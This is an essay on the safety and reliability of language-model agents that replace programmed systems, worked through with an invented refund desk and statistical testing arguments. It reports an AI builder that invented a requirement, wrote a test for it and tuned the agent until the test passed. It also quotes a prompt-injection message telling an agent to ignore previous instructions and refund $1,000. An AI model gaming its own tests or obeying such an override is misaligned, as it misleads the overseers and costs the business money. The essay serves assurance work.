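# Safety and reliability when language-model agents replace programmed systems

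## Programs, agents and what it means to assure them

Much of the routine decision-making in a large organisation happens in software. A tax authority's system works out what a household owes, and a shop's system approves or refuses refunds. For most of the history of computing, this software consisted of *programs*, in which people wrote down in advance, as explicit instructions or rules, what to do with each kind of input. In the mid-2020s organisations began to hand some of these tasks to *agents*. An agent is a language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, in a loop, to finish a task. The person who approves each replacement needs grounds for believing that the agent will not do serious damage.

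### The refund desk

Take an invented online retailer that receives one million refund requests a year. Its program is a rules engine, which checks a list of conditions in a fixed order. The customer fills in a form with an order number, an item and a reason chosen from a menu, and the engine applies these rules:

- If a field is empty or unreadable, send the request to staff.
- If the order belongs to another customer, or the retailer has already refunded it, refuse.
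- If the item is on the non-refundable list, refuse.
- If more than 30 days have passed since delivery, refuse, unless the reason is "damaged", in which case the limit is 60 days.
- Otherwise refund the price paid, less a 10 percent restocking fee if the reason is "changed my mind".

A customer changes her mind about a $40 lamp twelve days after delivery. Her request passes every check, and the program refunds her $36. The same form will produce the same refund tomorrow, and anyone who wants to know why can find the line of code that determined the amount.

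Now suppose a customer sends this: "I bought two kettles last month and gave one to my mother. Hers has a cracked lid. I'd like the money back for that one only. Sorry, can't find the order number." A shop assistant would deal with it in two minutes. The engine finds no order number and puts the message in the staff queue, where about one request in five ends up. The retailer could write more rules, but each would handle only one more kind of missing information. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as a suitable job for an agent because it involves exceptions and judgment. The guide also recommends agents where a rule set has become too complicated to update safely, or where the input is ordinary language.

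### How an agent handles the message

The model at the centre of an agent has no direct access to the retailer's systems. It receives text and produces text, and ordinary code around it does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for software developers, describes the loop. At the refund desk it would go like this:

1. The retailer's code sends the model the refund policy in English, a description of each available tool, and the customer's message.
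2. The model produces a structured request: the name of a tool, here the customer lookup, and the values to give it, here the sender's email address.
3. The code runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
4. The model produces the next request, and the cycle repeats: find the order with two kettles, fetch the policy for kettles, check eligibility, refund $38 for one of them.
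5. The model produces a reply with no tool request in it. The loop ends and the code sends the reply to the customer.

One complete attempt of this kind, from message to reply, is a *run*.

The lamp request would go through the same loop and would probably also end in a $36 refund, but that result is not guaranteed. The engine applies the restocking fee through a line of code, whereas the agent relies on a sentence in a policy document, which the model's output usually follows but may not. The software picks each piece of the model's text by sampling from a set of probabilities, so two runs on an identical message can take different steps. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, give this variation as one reason developers must specify and test limits on an agent's behaviour across many possible paths.

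When an agent replaces a programmed system, its tools may still enforce some of the old rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on simulated retail and airline desks. The airline's booking software rejects a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, but it lets the agent decide how many bags to charge for, even though the written policy fixes the allowance. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk very similar to the retail one, with seven tools and a written procedure. Its refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as Mohammadi says a real payments system would. If a retailer switches off its rules engine, the agent can therefore break any rule that nobody has rebuilt into the tools.

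### Full and partial replacement

The retailer can use a language model without making it an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from "workflows", in which code written in advance controls the sequence and calls a model at certain points. OpenAI likewise does not count an application as an agent if it contains a language model but does not let the model control the flow of work.

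A partial replacement of the refund desk might use the model only to read messages. The model would turn the kettle message into a form (one kettle, reason "damaged"), code would find the order from the email address, and the rules engine would decide as before. The model could still wrongly record "damaged" for a customer who had merely changed his mind, which would waive the fee and double the deadline, but it could not refund $380 for a $38 kettle. Testing would also be simpler, since a tester could compare each form with the original message. This arrangement works less well when the next step depends on the result of the last one. If the order contains two different kettles, the system would need to ask the customer which one broke, and it could do that only if the programmers had foreseen the case.

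Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works, and warns that an agent's autonomy brings higher costs and the possibility of compounding errors. OpenAI tells developers to confirm that a task needs an agent, since a deterministic solution may otherwise be enough. Both companies sell the models, so their advice to use them less deserves some weight.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research on agents, that a tool can be less reliable if somebody reviews its output. An agent that issues refunds unattended has to be more reliable, because nobody checks a refund before it goes out, and it is hard to gather evidence that a full replacement of this kind is reliable enough.

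### Faults, failures and two kinds of checking

Engineers who build aircraft controls and railway signalling have settled terms for things going wrong, and these terms apply fairly well to agents. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a *failure* as a departure from the behaviour that people specified or could reasonably expect, and a *fault* as the defect that causes it.

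Suppose a programmer at the retailer made the engine count its 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery. This is a fault, but it may have no effect while parcels arrive promptly. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call such a fault dormant in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. If a parcel takes nine days to arrive and the customer asks to return it 25 days after delivery, the engine counts 34 days and refuses the return, which is a failure.

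*Verification*, checking that a system meets its written specification, would have caught this, because the code does not match the written rule, which says "delivery". If the written rule had said "dispatch", the engine would match its specification and still turn away customers whom the retailer meant to refund. Finding that error takes *validation*, which is checking that a system and its specification do what is needed in real use. Avižienis and colleagues count this case as a failure too, since a specification can describe a system's purpose badly. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but they do not claim this for validation, which depends on assumptions about the outside world.

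An agent's failure may be just as obvious as a program's, but the fault behind it may be much harder to find. If the agent refuses the same customer, the cause could be an ambiguous sentence in the policy, a poor tool description, or something in the model's billions of numerical settings that nobody can identify. This is one reason validation is harder for an agent than for a program. The specification often lacks detail as well, and a test is of little use if nobody has decided what the right answer is. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents and found that testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions, while requirements, the work of establishing what the system should do, accounted for the smallest.

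### Deciding whether a test went well

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a test result is right. For the rules engine, a clerk with a calculator can serve as the oracle. For an agent, the choice of oracle determines which failures anyone can see.

Yao and colleagues compare the retailer's database at the end of a run with the one correct end state, and check that the reply contains the necessary facts, such as the amount refunded. The method is fast and requires little subjective judgment. They concede that a run can pass and still break the policy, for example if the agent issues a return without the customer's required confirmation.

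Mohammadi measured blind spots of this kind. He scripted correct runs at the simulated desk and planted a single mistake in copies of them, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Of the 300 altered runs, 175 still ended in the correct refund or escalation to staff, so an oracle that checked only that outcome would have passed them. Mohammadi then tried a language model as the oracle and gave it only the customer's request and the final reply. In 200 of the altered runs, the planted mistake left the reply unchanged. The model flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these, depending on the type of mistake, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because its input was identical in both cases. A stronger model would face the same limit.

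When the same model was given every step of the run and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A refund agent might therefore promise customers a free replacement kettle for months without this oracle flagging it.

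### The mix of requests

A test result also depends on what goes into the test. The *operational profile* is the mix of inputs and conditions, with their frequencies, that a system meets in real use. Three quarters of Mohammadi's test runs contained a planted mistake, and about 85 percent of the reply-only oracle's alarms were for runs that really were wrong. Mohammadi calculates that if mistakes occurred in 5 percent of runs, only 9 percent of the same oracle's alarms would be correct.

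For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby insist that tests meant to estimate a failure rate must be drawn at random from an accurate operational profile, and they add that simply using a system "randomly" does not achieve this. Replacing the program changes the profile, so the retailer's year of logged requests is only a partial guide to the new one. Those logs record what people entered in a form with three fields. Customers who can write freely will plead, ramble and describe their personal lives, and a few will send messages like OpenAI's example of a malicious one, which contains an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. Such a message would have had no effect in any of the rules engine's fields.

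### Hazards and assurance

A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of harm. At the refund desk, a tool that accepts any amount for any account is a hazard even if no one has misused it yet. One established method for finding hazards is to take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI systems may need extra prompts such as "is a lie" or "is biased". Asking what would happen if a reply were a lie reveals little about the rules engine, because it sends only replies that the staff wrote beforehand. Asking the same about the agent reveals that it could confirm a refund it never issued.

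*Assurance* means justifying a claim that failures of a stated kind will stay below a stated rate. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work that has made AI more reliable, but say that it does not amount to assurance because it gives no justified bound on failures. They tentatively suggest that weak assurance might support a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion, the level they associate with fatal accidents in aircraft. Applied to each of the retailer's refund requests, these rates would allow about a thousand failures a year, one a year, and one in a thousand years. The claim has to specify which failures it covers, because a thousand payments to the wrong bank account would matter far more than a thousand misworded apologies.

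### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define *reliability* as continuity of correct service and *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences. Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and safety concerns how much harm follows. People often confuse the two, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this is a serious mistake. The paper's example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as touchdown, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The craft crashed even though the legs and the software both performed as specified. The paper adds that the two properties can conflict, so that improving one makes the other worse.

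Suppose the refund desk's rules engine wrongly refuses 20,000 customers a year, nearly all of whom complain and get their money a week later. The agent mishandles only 5,000 requests, but in one of those runs it refunds every order that a fraudster's account has ever placed, and the money can't be recovered. This is a *severe failure*, meaning one that does far more harm than an ordinary error or can't be undone. The agent is four times as reliable as the engine but may well be less safe. An agent could also be safer but less reliable than the engine. If it passed every request to staff, it would be useless, though it would never pay a fraudster.

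An agent can also fail harmlessly. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones. At the refund desk, a safe failure would be handing a puzzling message to staff. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plain success rate gives a formatting slip and a deleted file the same weight. The paper treats safety as part of reliability but leaves it out of the overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

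Before the retailer switches off the rules engine, it needs an upper limit on the agent's rate of severe failures and reasons to believe the agent will stay within it. It could study the agent's design, test it on simulated customers, run it beside the old program, look at what has happened at other firms, or add checks and human reviewers. Which of these could justify the replacement, and how low a rate of severe failures could they support?

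## What inspecting the design shows

People who approve critical software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, read it as well as test it. Such systems must fail so rarely that testing alone would take far too long to show it, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, so assessors also look for reasons to believe that the software contains few faults or none. This confidence lets them draw stronger conclusions from later tests, using a statistical method called conservative Bayesian inference. If nobody can inspect an agent in the same way, its owner loses both the confidence and the stronger conclusions from tests.

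### What assessors look at

The retailer's rules engine is well suited to inspection. An assessor could begin by *tracing*, which means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests for that code. She may find a requirement that nobody implemented or, working back from the code, lines that match no requirement.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The simplest measure counts the lines that ran at least once. For the most critical software in civil aircraft, the DO-178C guideline asks for more: the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The engine's deadline involves three conditions, namely whether more than 30 days have passed, whether the reason is "damaged", and whether more than 60 days have passed. Four requests are enough to cover them:

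| Days since delivery | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | changed my mind | refund |
| 45 | changed my mind | refuse |
| 45 | damaged | refund |
| 70 | damaged | refuse |

Each row differs from the row above in one condition, and the result changes each time.

Assessors also use *review*, in which a second person reads the rules and the code, and *proof*, in which a person or a software tool shows mathematically that a statement is true for every possible input. For example, the engine pays either the full price or 90 percent of it, so it can never pay customers more than they spent. Testers could not establish this by trying requests one at a time.

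These methods work well here because the engine sorts requests into only 55 groups and treats every request in a group alike. One group contains all incomplete forms. The other 54 divide complete forms by the order (valid, someone else's or already refunded), the item (refundable or not), the time since delivery (up to 30 days, 31 to 60, or more) and the reason ("damaged", "changed my mind" or anything else). An assessor could check all 55 groups in an afternoon.

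### Three verification tasks on the rules engine

Before anyone verifies a system, its designers have to identify the hazards and decide what the system must do. Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks, adapted from a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States.

*Intent* means showing that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The retailer requires that customers with a valid claim get their money back and that nobody else does. Its specification is the list of five rules. An assessor might point out that one rule refuses any request on an order the retailer has already refunded, so the engine would turn away a customer who returned a lamp last week and now wants to return a toaster from the same order. Intent also depends on assumptions about the outside world, such as that couriers record a delivery on the day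 it happens.

*Correctness* means showing that the code does what the specification says. Tracing would expose a deadline that the engine counted from dispatch.

*Innocuity* requires assessors to show that anything in the system that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a mathematical library that programmers install for a few trigonometric functions but that also contains many other functions.

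The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a failure of this kind. In 2003 it stopped using Power Peg, a function that sent out share orders, but left the code on its servers. In the summer of 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began to send orders and did not stop, because years earlier programmers had moved Power Peg's check for whether a customer's order was complete. Knight traded almost 400 million shares in about 45 minutes. Power Peg served no current requirement, so tracing the code back to requirements would have revealed it.

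### The same tasks on the agent

To check intent, reviewers can read the refund policy and the tool descriptions, and ask the question about the toaster as they would for the engine. But the policy does not cover most of what customers might write. Bloomfield and Rushby say that learned components are likely to have no proper specification, and that only statistical observation can then support claims of intent or correctness.

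To check correctness, an assessor can trace, review and test the loop and the tools as before, because they are ordinary software. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that existing tools could also prove that the code that executes the model contains no run-time errors. The trained model, however, contains no line of code for the restocking fee that an assessor could trace.

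British nuclear regulators expect two kinds of evidence about a computer-based system: that its developers followed good practice throughout, and that independent assessors found it fit for purpose. Adelard sees problems with both. Good practice for building learned components is still changing quickly, and outside assessors can often do little with a trained model except test it as a black box. The report suggests treating the training data as the real specification, since the data determine the model's behaviour. This is little help to the retailer, because it did not choose the data for its general-purpose model and probably can't see them.

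Innocuity is the hardest property to show. The model can write poems, translate Portuguese and produce computer code, and a refund desk requires hardly any of this. An assessor can search the program for calls to the mathematical library's unused functions and confirm that there are none, but nobody can search a model to confirm that no customer's message will bring out an unwanted ability. The retailer can still limit the effects of the model's output, for instance with guards.

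### The argument in five premises

These difficulties belong to a more general argument that agents are harder to validate than programs:

1. People write down only part of what an agent must do.
2. No part of the model corresponds to a particular requirement.
3. A correct result on one input does not show that similar inputs will go well.
4. The inputs are open language, so nobody can list them.
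5. An update to the model can change any behaviour, so earlier evidence may lapse.

The premises are not equally strong, and some of them apply to programs too.

### Unwritten requirements

Adelard points out that if people could state the right output for every input, they could probably write a program and do without AI. An organisation's written policy can differ from what it wants in quite mundane ways. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks from τ-bench's simulated airline and retail desks that four leading models consistently failed. The retail policy lets customers exchange an item for the same product with a different option, such as another colour. In one task, a customer receives a broken chair and wants an identical one. Read literally, the policy forbids this exchange, but the expected answer allows it, so an agent that obeys the policy fails the task.

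Choi and colleagues then gave agents corrections from a simulated developer. Existing memory methods, which assume the policy is correct, achieved almost no success on such tasks. A method that let the agent revise its reading of the policy closed up to 82 percent of the shortfall against a human reference. However, other researchers had reported these cases as errors in τ-bench's answer key, and Choi and colleagues chose to treat the key as right and the policy as wrong. The cases illustrate what a policy gap looks like but provide little evidence of how common such gaps are.

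Some requirements are never written down. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, asked AI systems to build customer-service agents from a business's records. In some tasks, 20 to 25 requirements were available only from the client, played by a language model. Agents scored 0.16 on average when their builders asked the client nothing and 0.50 when their builders asked at least four questions, although careful builders may also have done other things better. One builder could not find a rule that the records mentioned, so it invented one, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed.

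Programs also suffer from missing requirements, as the toaster shows, but a programmer has to decide in advance what the engine will do with a request it can't classify, and the retailer's programmers chose to send it to staff. An agent may improvise an answer, and nobody will notice the gap in the policy. The prospects for safety are better. Bloomfield and Rushby think designers can identify the hazards of an AI system with a specific function, though this may require new methods. The retailer can't write down the right reply to every message, but it can write "never refund more than the customer paid". A few complete rules of this kind might cover most of the severe failures.

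### Looking for a rule inside the model

Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks by counting how many neurons the tests activate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, object that, unlike a program variable, a neuron has no clear meaning, and that a layer of neurons does not correspond to a program statement. High coverage may therefore be unrelated to the property the tester cares about. The retailer's tests could activate every neuron in the model without ever involving a restocking fee.

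Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might overcome this. If researchers could find the part of the model that handles the fee, an assessor could inspect it. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network to imitate part of the model. The second network has many "features", only a few of which are active at once, and researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

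Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the labels stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In their example, the active features for a sentence about culture refer to growing a pathogen. After some words are replaced with synonyms, the active features refer to workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would let a dangerous request through. For five small open models, the researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after the worst rewording they could find, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79 when they replaced a single word, depending on the model and the type of replacement, and between 0.13 and 0.54 when a language model rephrased the sentence.

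The stand-ins may be only part of the problem. GPT-2, one of the models, changed its prediction of the next word in 21 percent of the cases where one word was replaced, so the model's own internal workings may have shifted. Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how much a model and its stand-in can differ, which they believe are the first formal guarantees in this field. But their tools can't yet handle a whole model, so they worked one layer at a time. Even after they retrained a stand-in for GPT-2 to make it more faithful, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording.

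In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the whole field and asked whether understanding models makes them safer. They describe uses in monitoring and steering models, but write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that testing handles badly. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. For now, interpretability could give the retailer's testers some leads, and perhaps an extra alarm while the agent runs, but it can't replace tracing. If the retailer rents its model over the internet, it won't have access to the model's internal workings.

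### From one message to the next

A tester who sees the engine refund a lamp after 12 days knows it will also refund one after 13, because no rule treats the two days differently. A program's behavior can change abruptly, as this one's does between day 30 and day 31, but the tester can see the boundary in the code and test both sides. Adelard writes that a learned model's output is often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", with edge cases that testers cannot locate in advance. A tester who sees an agent handle two messages correctly therefore learns little about the messages in between, and even an identical message may lead to a different run.

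GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a leading model of 2026 is surely much less sensitive to a synonym. The retailer would have to measure how much less sensitive it is, because it can't prove this. Some methods can prove that small changes to an input don't affect a network's output, but Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that these methods worked only for small networks or for changes to a small part of the input. Ladner and Althoff's layer-by-layer proofs suggest that network size is still an obstacle.

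Open language is a serious obstacle to inspection only when combined with the model's unpredictable boundaries between groups of inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^120 possible messages of 30 words, and although nearly all are gibberish, the sensible ones are still far too many to test. The engine's form also accepts an enormous number of combinations of orders, items and dates, but this doesn't prevent inspection because the code sorts them into 55 groups, whereas nobody knows what the agent's groups are.

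Neither premise rules out statistical evidence. A tester can estimate how often the agent fails without knowing anything about groups, though that rate doesn't guarantee how the agent will handle any particular message. The retailer can also narrow the range of conditions the agent faces, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the operational design domain. It might give the agent only orders below $100, a limit that ordinary code can check. Admitting only honest messages would be much harder, since recognising them may take another model.

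### When the model changes

A programmer who corrects the toaster rule can work out which requests the change affects and focus her tests on those. Adelard says that for all but the simplest learned models, nobody can predict what a modification will do, and that a correction can alter behaviour on inputs the model previously handled well. Agents often depend on another company's models, so the retailer may face such changes without asking for them.

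*AgentSPEX* (2026), which introduces a language for specifying agents, includes a direct test of a model upgrade. In its experiments, three coding agents attempted 500 software problems, first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then with its successor, Opus 4.6. All three scored lower with the newer model, by 0.2, 1.2 and 6.8 percentage points. The two smaller drops amount to one problem and six problems and could easily be due to chance, which is a less likely explanation for the largest drop, of 34 problems. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, reports that in an earlier benchmark a leading model slightly improved a general agent but made several specialised ones worse. When MuninAI's developers switched to a different family of models, the software serving the new model added stray markers to about 3 percent of tool names, and the model then produced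 faulty tool requests.

An average can also hide changes in both directions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports a test in which successive versions of several models graded how relevant a text was to a search query, using the same instructions. One new version of Google's Gemini Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than the old one, yet it got 5.7 percent of the cases wrong that the old one had got right. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement from 56 to 36 percent with one set of instructions and raised it from 39 to 45 percent with another. These models were judges and took no actions, but the result also matters for agents because, if the retailer uses a language model as its test oracle, an update to the oracle could change the test results while the agent stays the same.

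*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks and found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that consistently revealed which cases an update had broken.

The retailer can protect itself to some extent by staying with one version of the model. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the version, recording it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded cases at each update. It warns that models in the cloud may still change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a possible example, in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and the model's code failed one of them the next. The study suggests that the service had changed without notice, but a single failure is weak evidence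 of this because models vary from run to run.

Replaying old cases from a clean start may also miss the effects of inherited history. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a larger model took over a smaller one's working history in simulated shopping and travel planning. It then checked its own work less, almost as little as the smaller model did. A new refund agent that inherits its predecessor's notes on customers might likewise behave differently than it did in the tests.

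All of this evidence comes from benchmarks and small trials, not from a live service going through an upgrade. It supports a moderate version of the premise. Earlier results are still useful after an update because the new model often behaves much like the old one, but the retailer has to rerun the tests to find out where the two differ.

### Programs that defeated inspection

Knight's disaster shows that people can fail to inspect a program even when they are able to. The case of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, is worse. The Post Office introduced it in 1999, and it reported shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the software could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of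 the convictions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention how hard it was to demonstrate Horizon's failures conclusively as a reason to treat a system's logs as critical. Horizon's code consisted entirely of explicit instructions, but the defendants had no practical means of examining it.

A fair comparison therefore compares the agent with the engine the retailer actually has. After 15 years of promotions and emergency fixes, the five rules might have grown to tens of thousands of lines, and Bensalem and colleagues note that formal verification is already difficult for programs of several thousand lines. The retailer might then have to rely on tests and past performance for the engine too. The engine would still have one advantage, because after a failure its programmers could usually find the faulty line, correct it and work out which other requests the correction affects.

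## What failure-free testing shows

An assessor who can't inspect an agent can still run it many times and count the failures. Suppose the retailer gives the new agent 3,000 requests, drawn at random from the kind it expects to receive, and finds no severe failures. The result is encouraging, but an agent that would cause 1,000 severe failures in its first year could also have produced it.

### The 3/p rule

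Let p be the probability that a run ends in a severe failure. A run avoids one with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is about 5 percent, so an agent with that failure rate would pass the retailer's test about once in 20 attempts. When an agent does pass, statisticians say they have 95 percent confidence that p is below one in 1,000.

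Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the number of runs for any other limit p, n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p when p is small. For 99 percent confidence, n is about 4.6/p.

| Limit on p | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure | Time for the retailer to receive the number in the second column |
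|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 26 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 110 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 30 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 300 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 3,000 years |

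The same arithmetic produces a well-known figure about self-driving cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that they do at least as well.

The retailer can run many copies of the agent at once on recorded or simulated requests instead of waiting for real customers. But somebody has to decide whether each run went well. If a clerk needs one minute per run, reviewing 3,000 runs takes 50 hours, and reviewing three million takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. An automated oracle is faster but also makes mistakes. Some experimental methods can estimate the rate of rare failures with far fewer runs, but they need additional assumptions.

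### When a run fails

In the table, a single failure raises the number of tests required by more than half. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) works through a case from a nuclear power station. The station's owner offered to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it was needed. This takes 4,603 simulated emergencies if the software never fails, 6,636 if it fails once, and nearly 18,800 if it fails nine times.

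If a reactor's shutdown system failed a test, engineers would correct the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright showed that simply repeating the original test can be too lenient, even though it ignores the earlier successes, because a system that never improves will eventually pass if its owner repeats the test often enough. Under their rule, if the system fails on the first emergency, the corrected system must handle another 6,634 without a failure, which is many more than the original test required. If it fails on the last emergency of the original test, the corrected system must handle only 2,033 more.

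The rule assumes that the correction does not introduce a worse fault. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn against taking this for granted with machine learning, where repeated repairs might only make the failure rate fluctuate. The agent's successful runs before a correction are therefore weaker evidence of its reliability afterward than a program's would be.

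### Rates beyond the reach of testing

American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Engineers translate this into a rate of about one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even 1,000 copies of a system running side by side would need more than a century to accumulate that many hours.

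Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone can't establish rates like this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined two apparent shortcuts.

Engineers can estimate a program's future reliability by removing each bug they find in testing and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's probability of failure per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard required of a flight-control system, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing on average.

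The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program, run all three, and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their versions may fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Engineers would therefore have to measure the rate of simultaneous failures. That rate must be as low as the failure rate they want for the whole system, so measuring it would take just as much testing as they would need without the shortcut.

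In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that a system could be much worse than required and still pass any test its owner could feasibly run. By their rule of thumb, if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50 percent chance of running another n hours without failing. More generally, if every probability of failure per run seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of m more clean runs after n clean runs is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). When m is ten times n, that chance is about 9 percent.

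### What inspection adds

Commercial aircraft have an excellent safety record even though, according to Bishop and colleagues, Western regulators don't ask for statistical evidence that software design faults are rare enough. Instead, they ask the manufacturer to show that it followed demanding practices, such as those in DO-178C.

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two ways software can get through its working life without a dangerous failure: it has no dangerous fault, or it has one that never causes a failure. The paper considers a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights in 30 years. If a critical system fails once in ten million flights, the chance of at least one failure in those 30 years is still about 30 percent. But if inspection justifies 90 percent confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, the chance of a failure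 is at most 10 percent, however many flights there are.

In the remaining 10 percent of cases a fault exists, and it could be very serious. The guidance software of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, despite costly development and checking. Assessors therefore want tests as well, and conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to say, before the tests, how likely every possible failure rate is, which hardly anybody can do credibly. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask only for the probability that the system has no dangerous fault and assume the worst about everything else.

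The worst case after failure-free testing is a system with an intermediate failure rate, reliable enough to pass the tests but likely to fail in later use. A system that fails very often would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one that hardly ever fails will probably not fail in the next few years.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a system that assessors are 95 percent confident is free of faults. If it runs for n hours without failing, they say, it is likely to run for another 10n. Suppose for a moment that the retailer had this much prior confidence in its agent, and that the agent had completed 100,000 test runs without a severe failure. The calculation for the following year's million requests goes like this:

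1. Before the tests, there is a 5 percent chance that the agent is faulty. The worst failure rate to assume turns out to be about one in 410,000 runs.
2. An agent with that rate has a 78 percent chance of passing all 100,000 tests. The clean result therefore lowers the chance that the agent is faulty only slightly, from 5 to 4 percent.
3. If it is faulty, it has a 91 percent chance of at least one severe failure in the next million runs.
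4. The overall chance of a severe failure in that year is 91 percent of 4 percent, or 3.6 percent.

The retailer could thus be 96 percent confident of a year without a severe failure. With no prior knowledge, the same 100,000 runs would give it the 9 percent chance from Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning. Nearly all of the difference comes from the inspection. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives these worst-case results for other levels of prior confidence:

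| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Chance of no failure in another n runs | Chance of no failure in another 10n runs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |

### Extending confidence year by year

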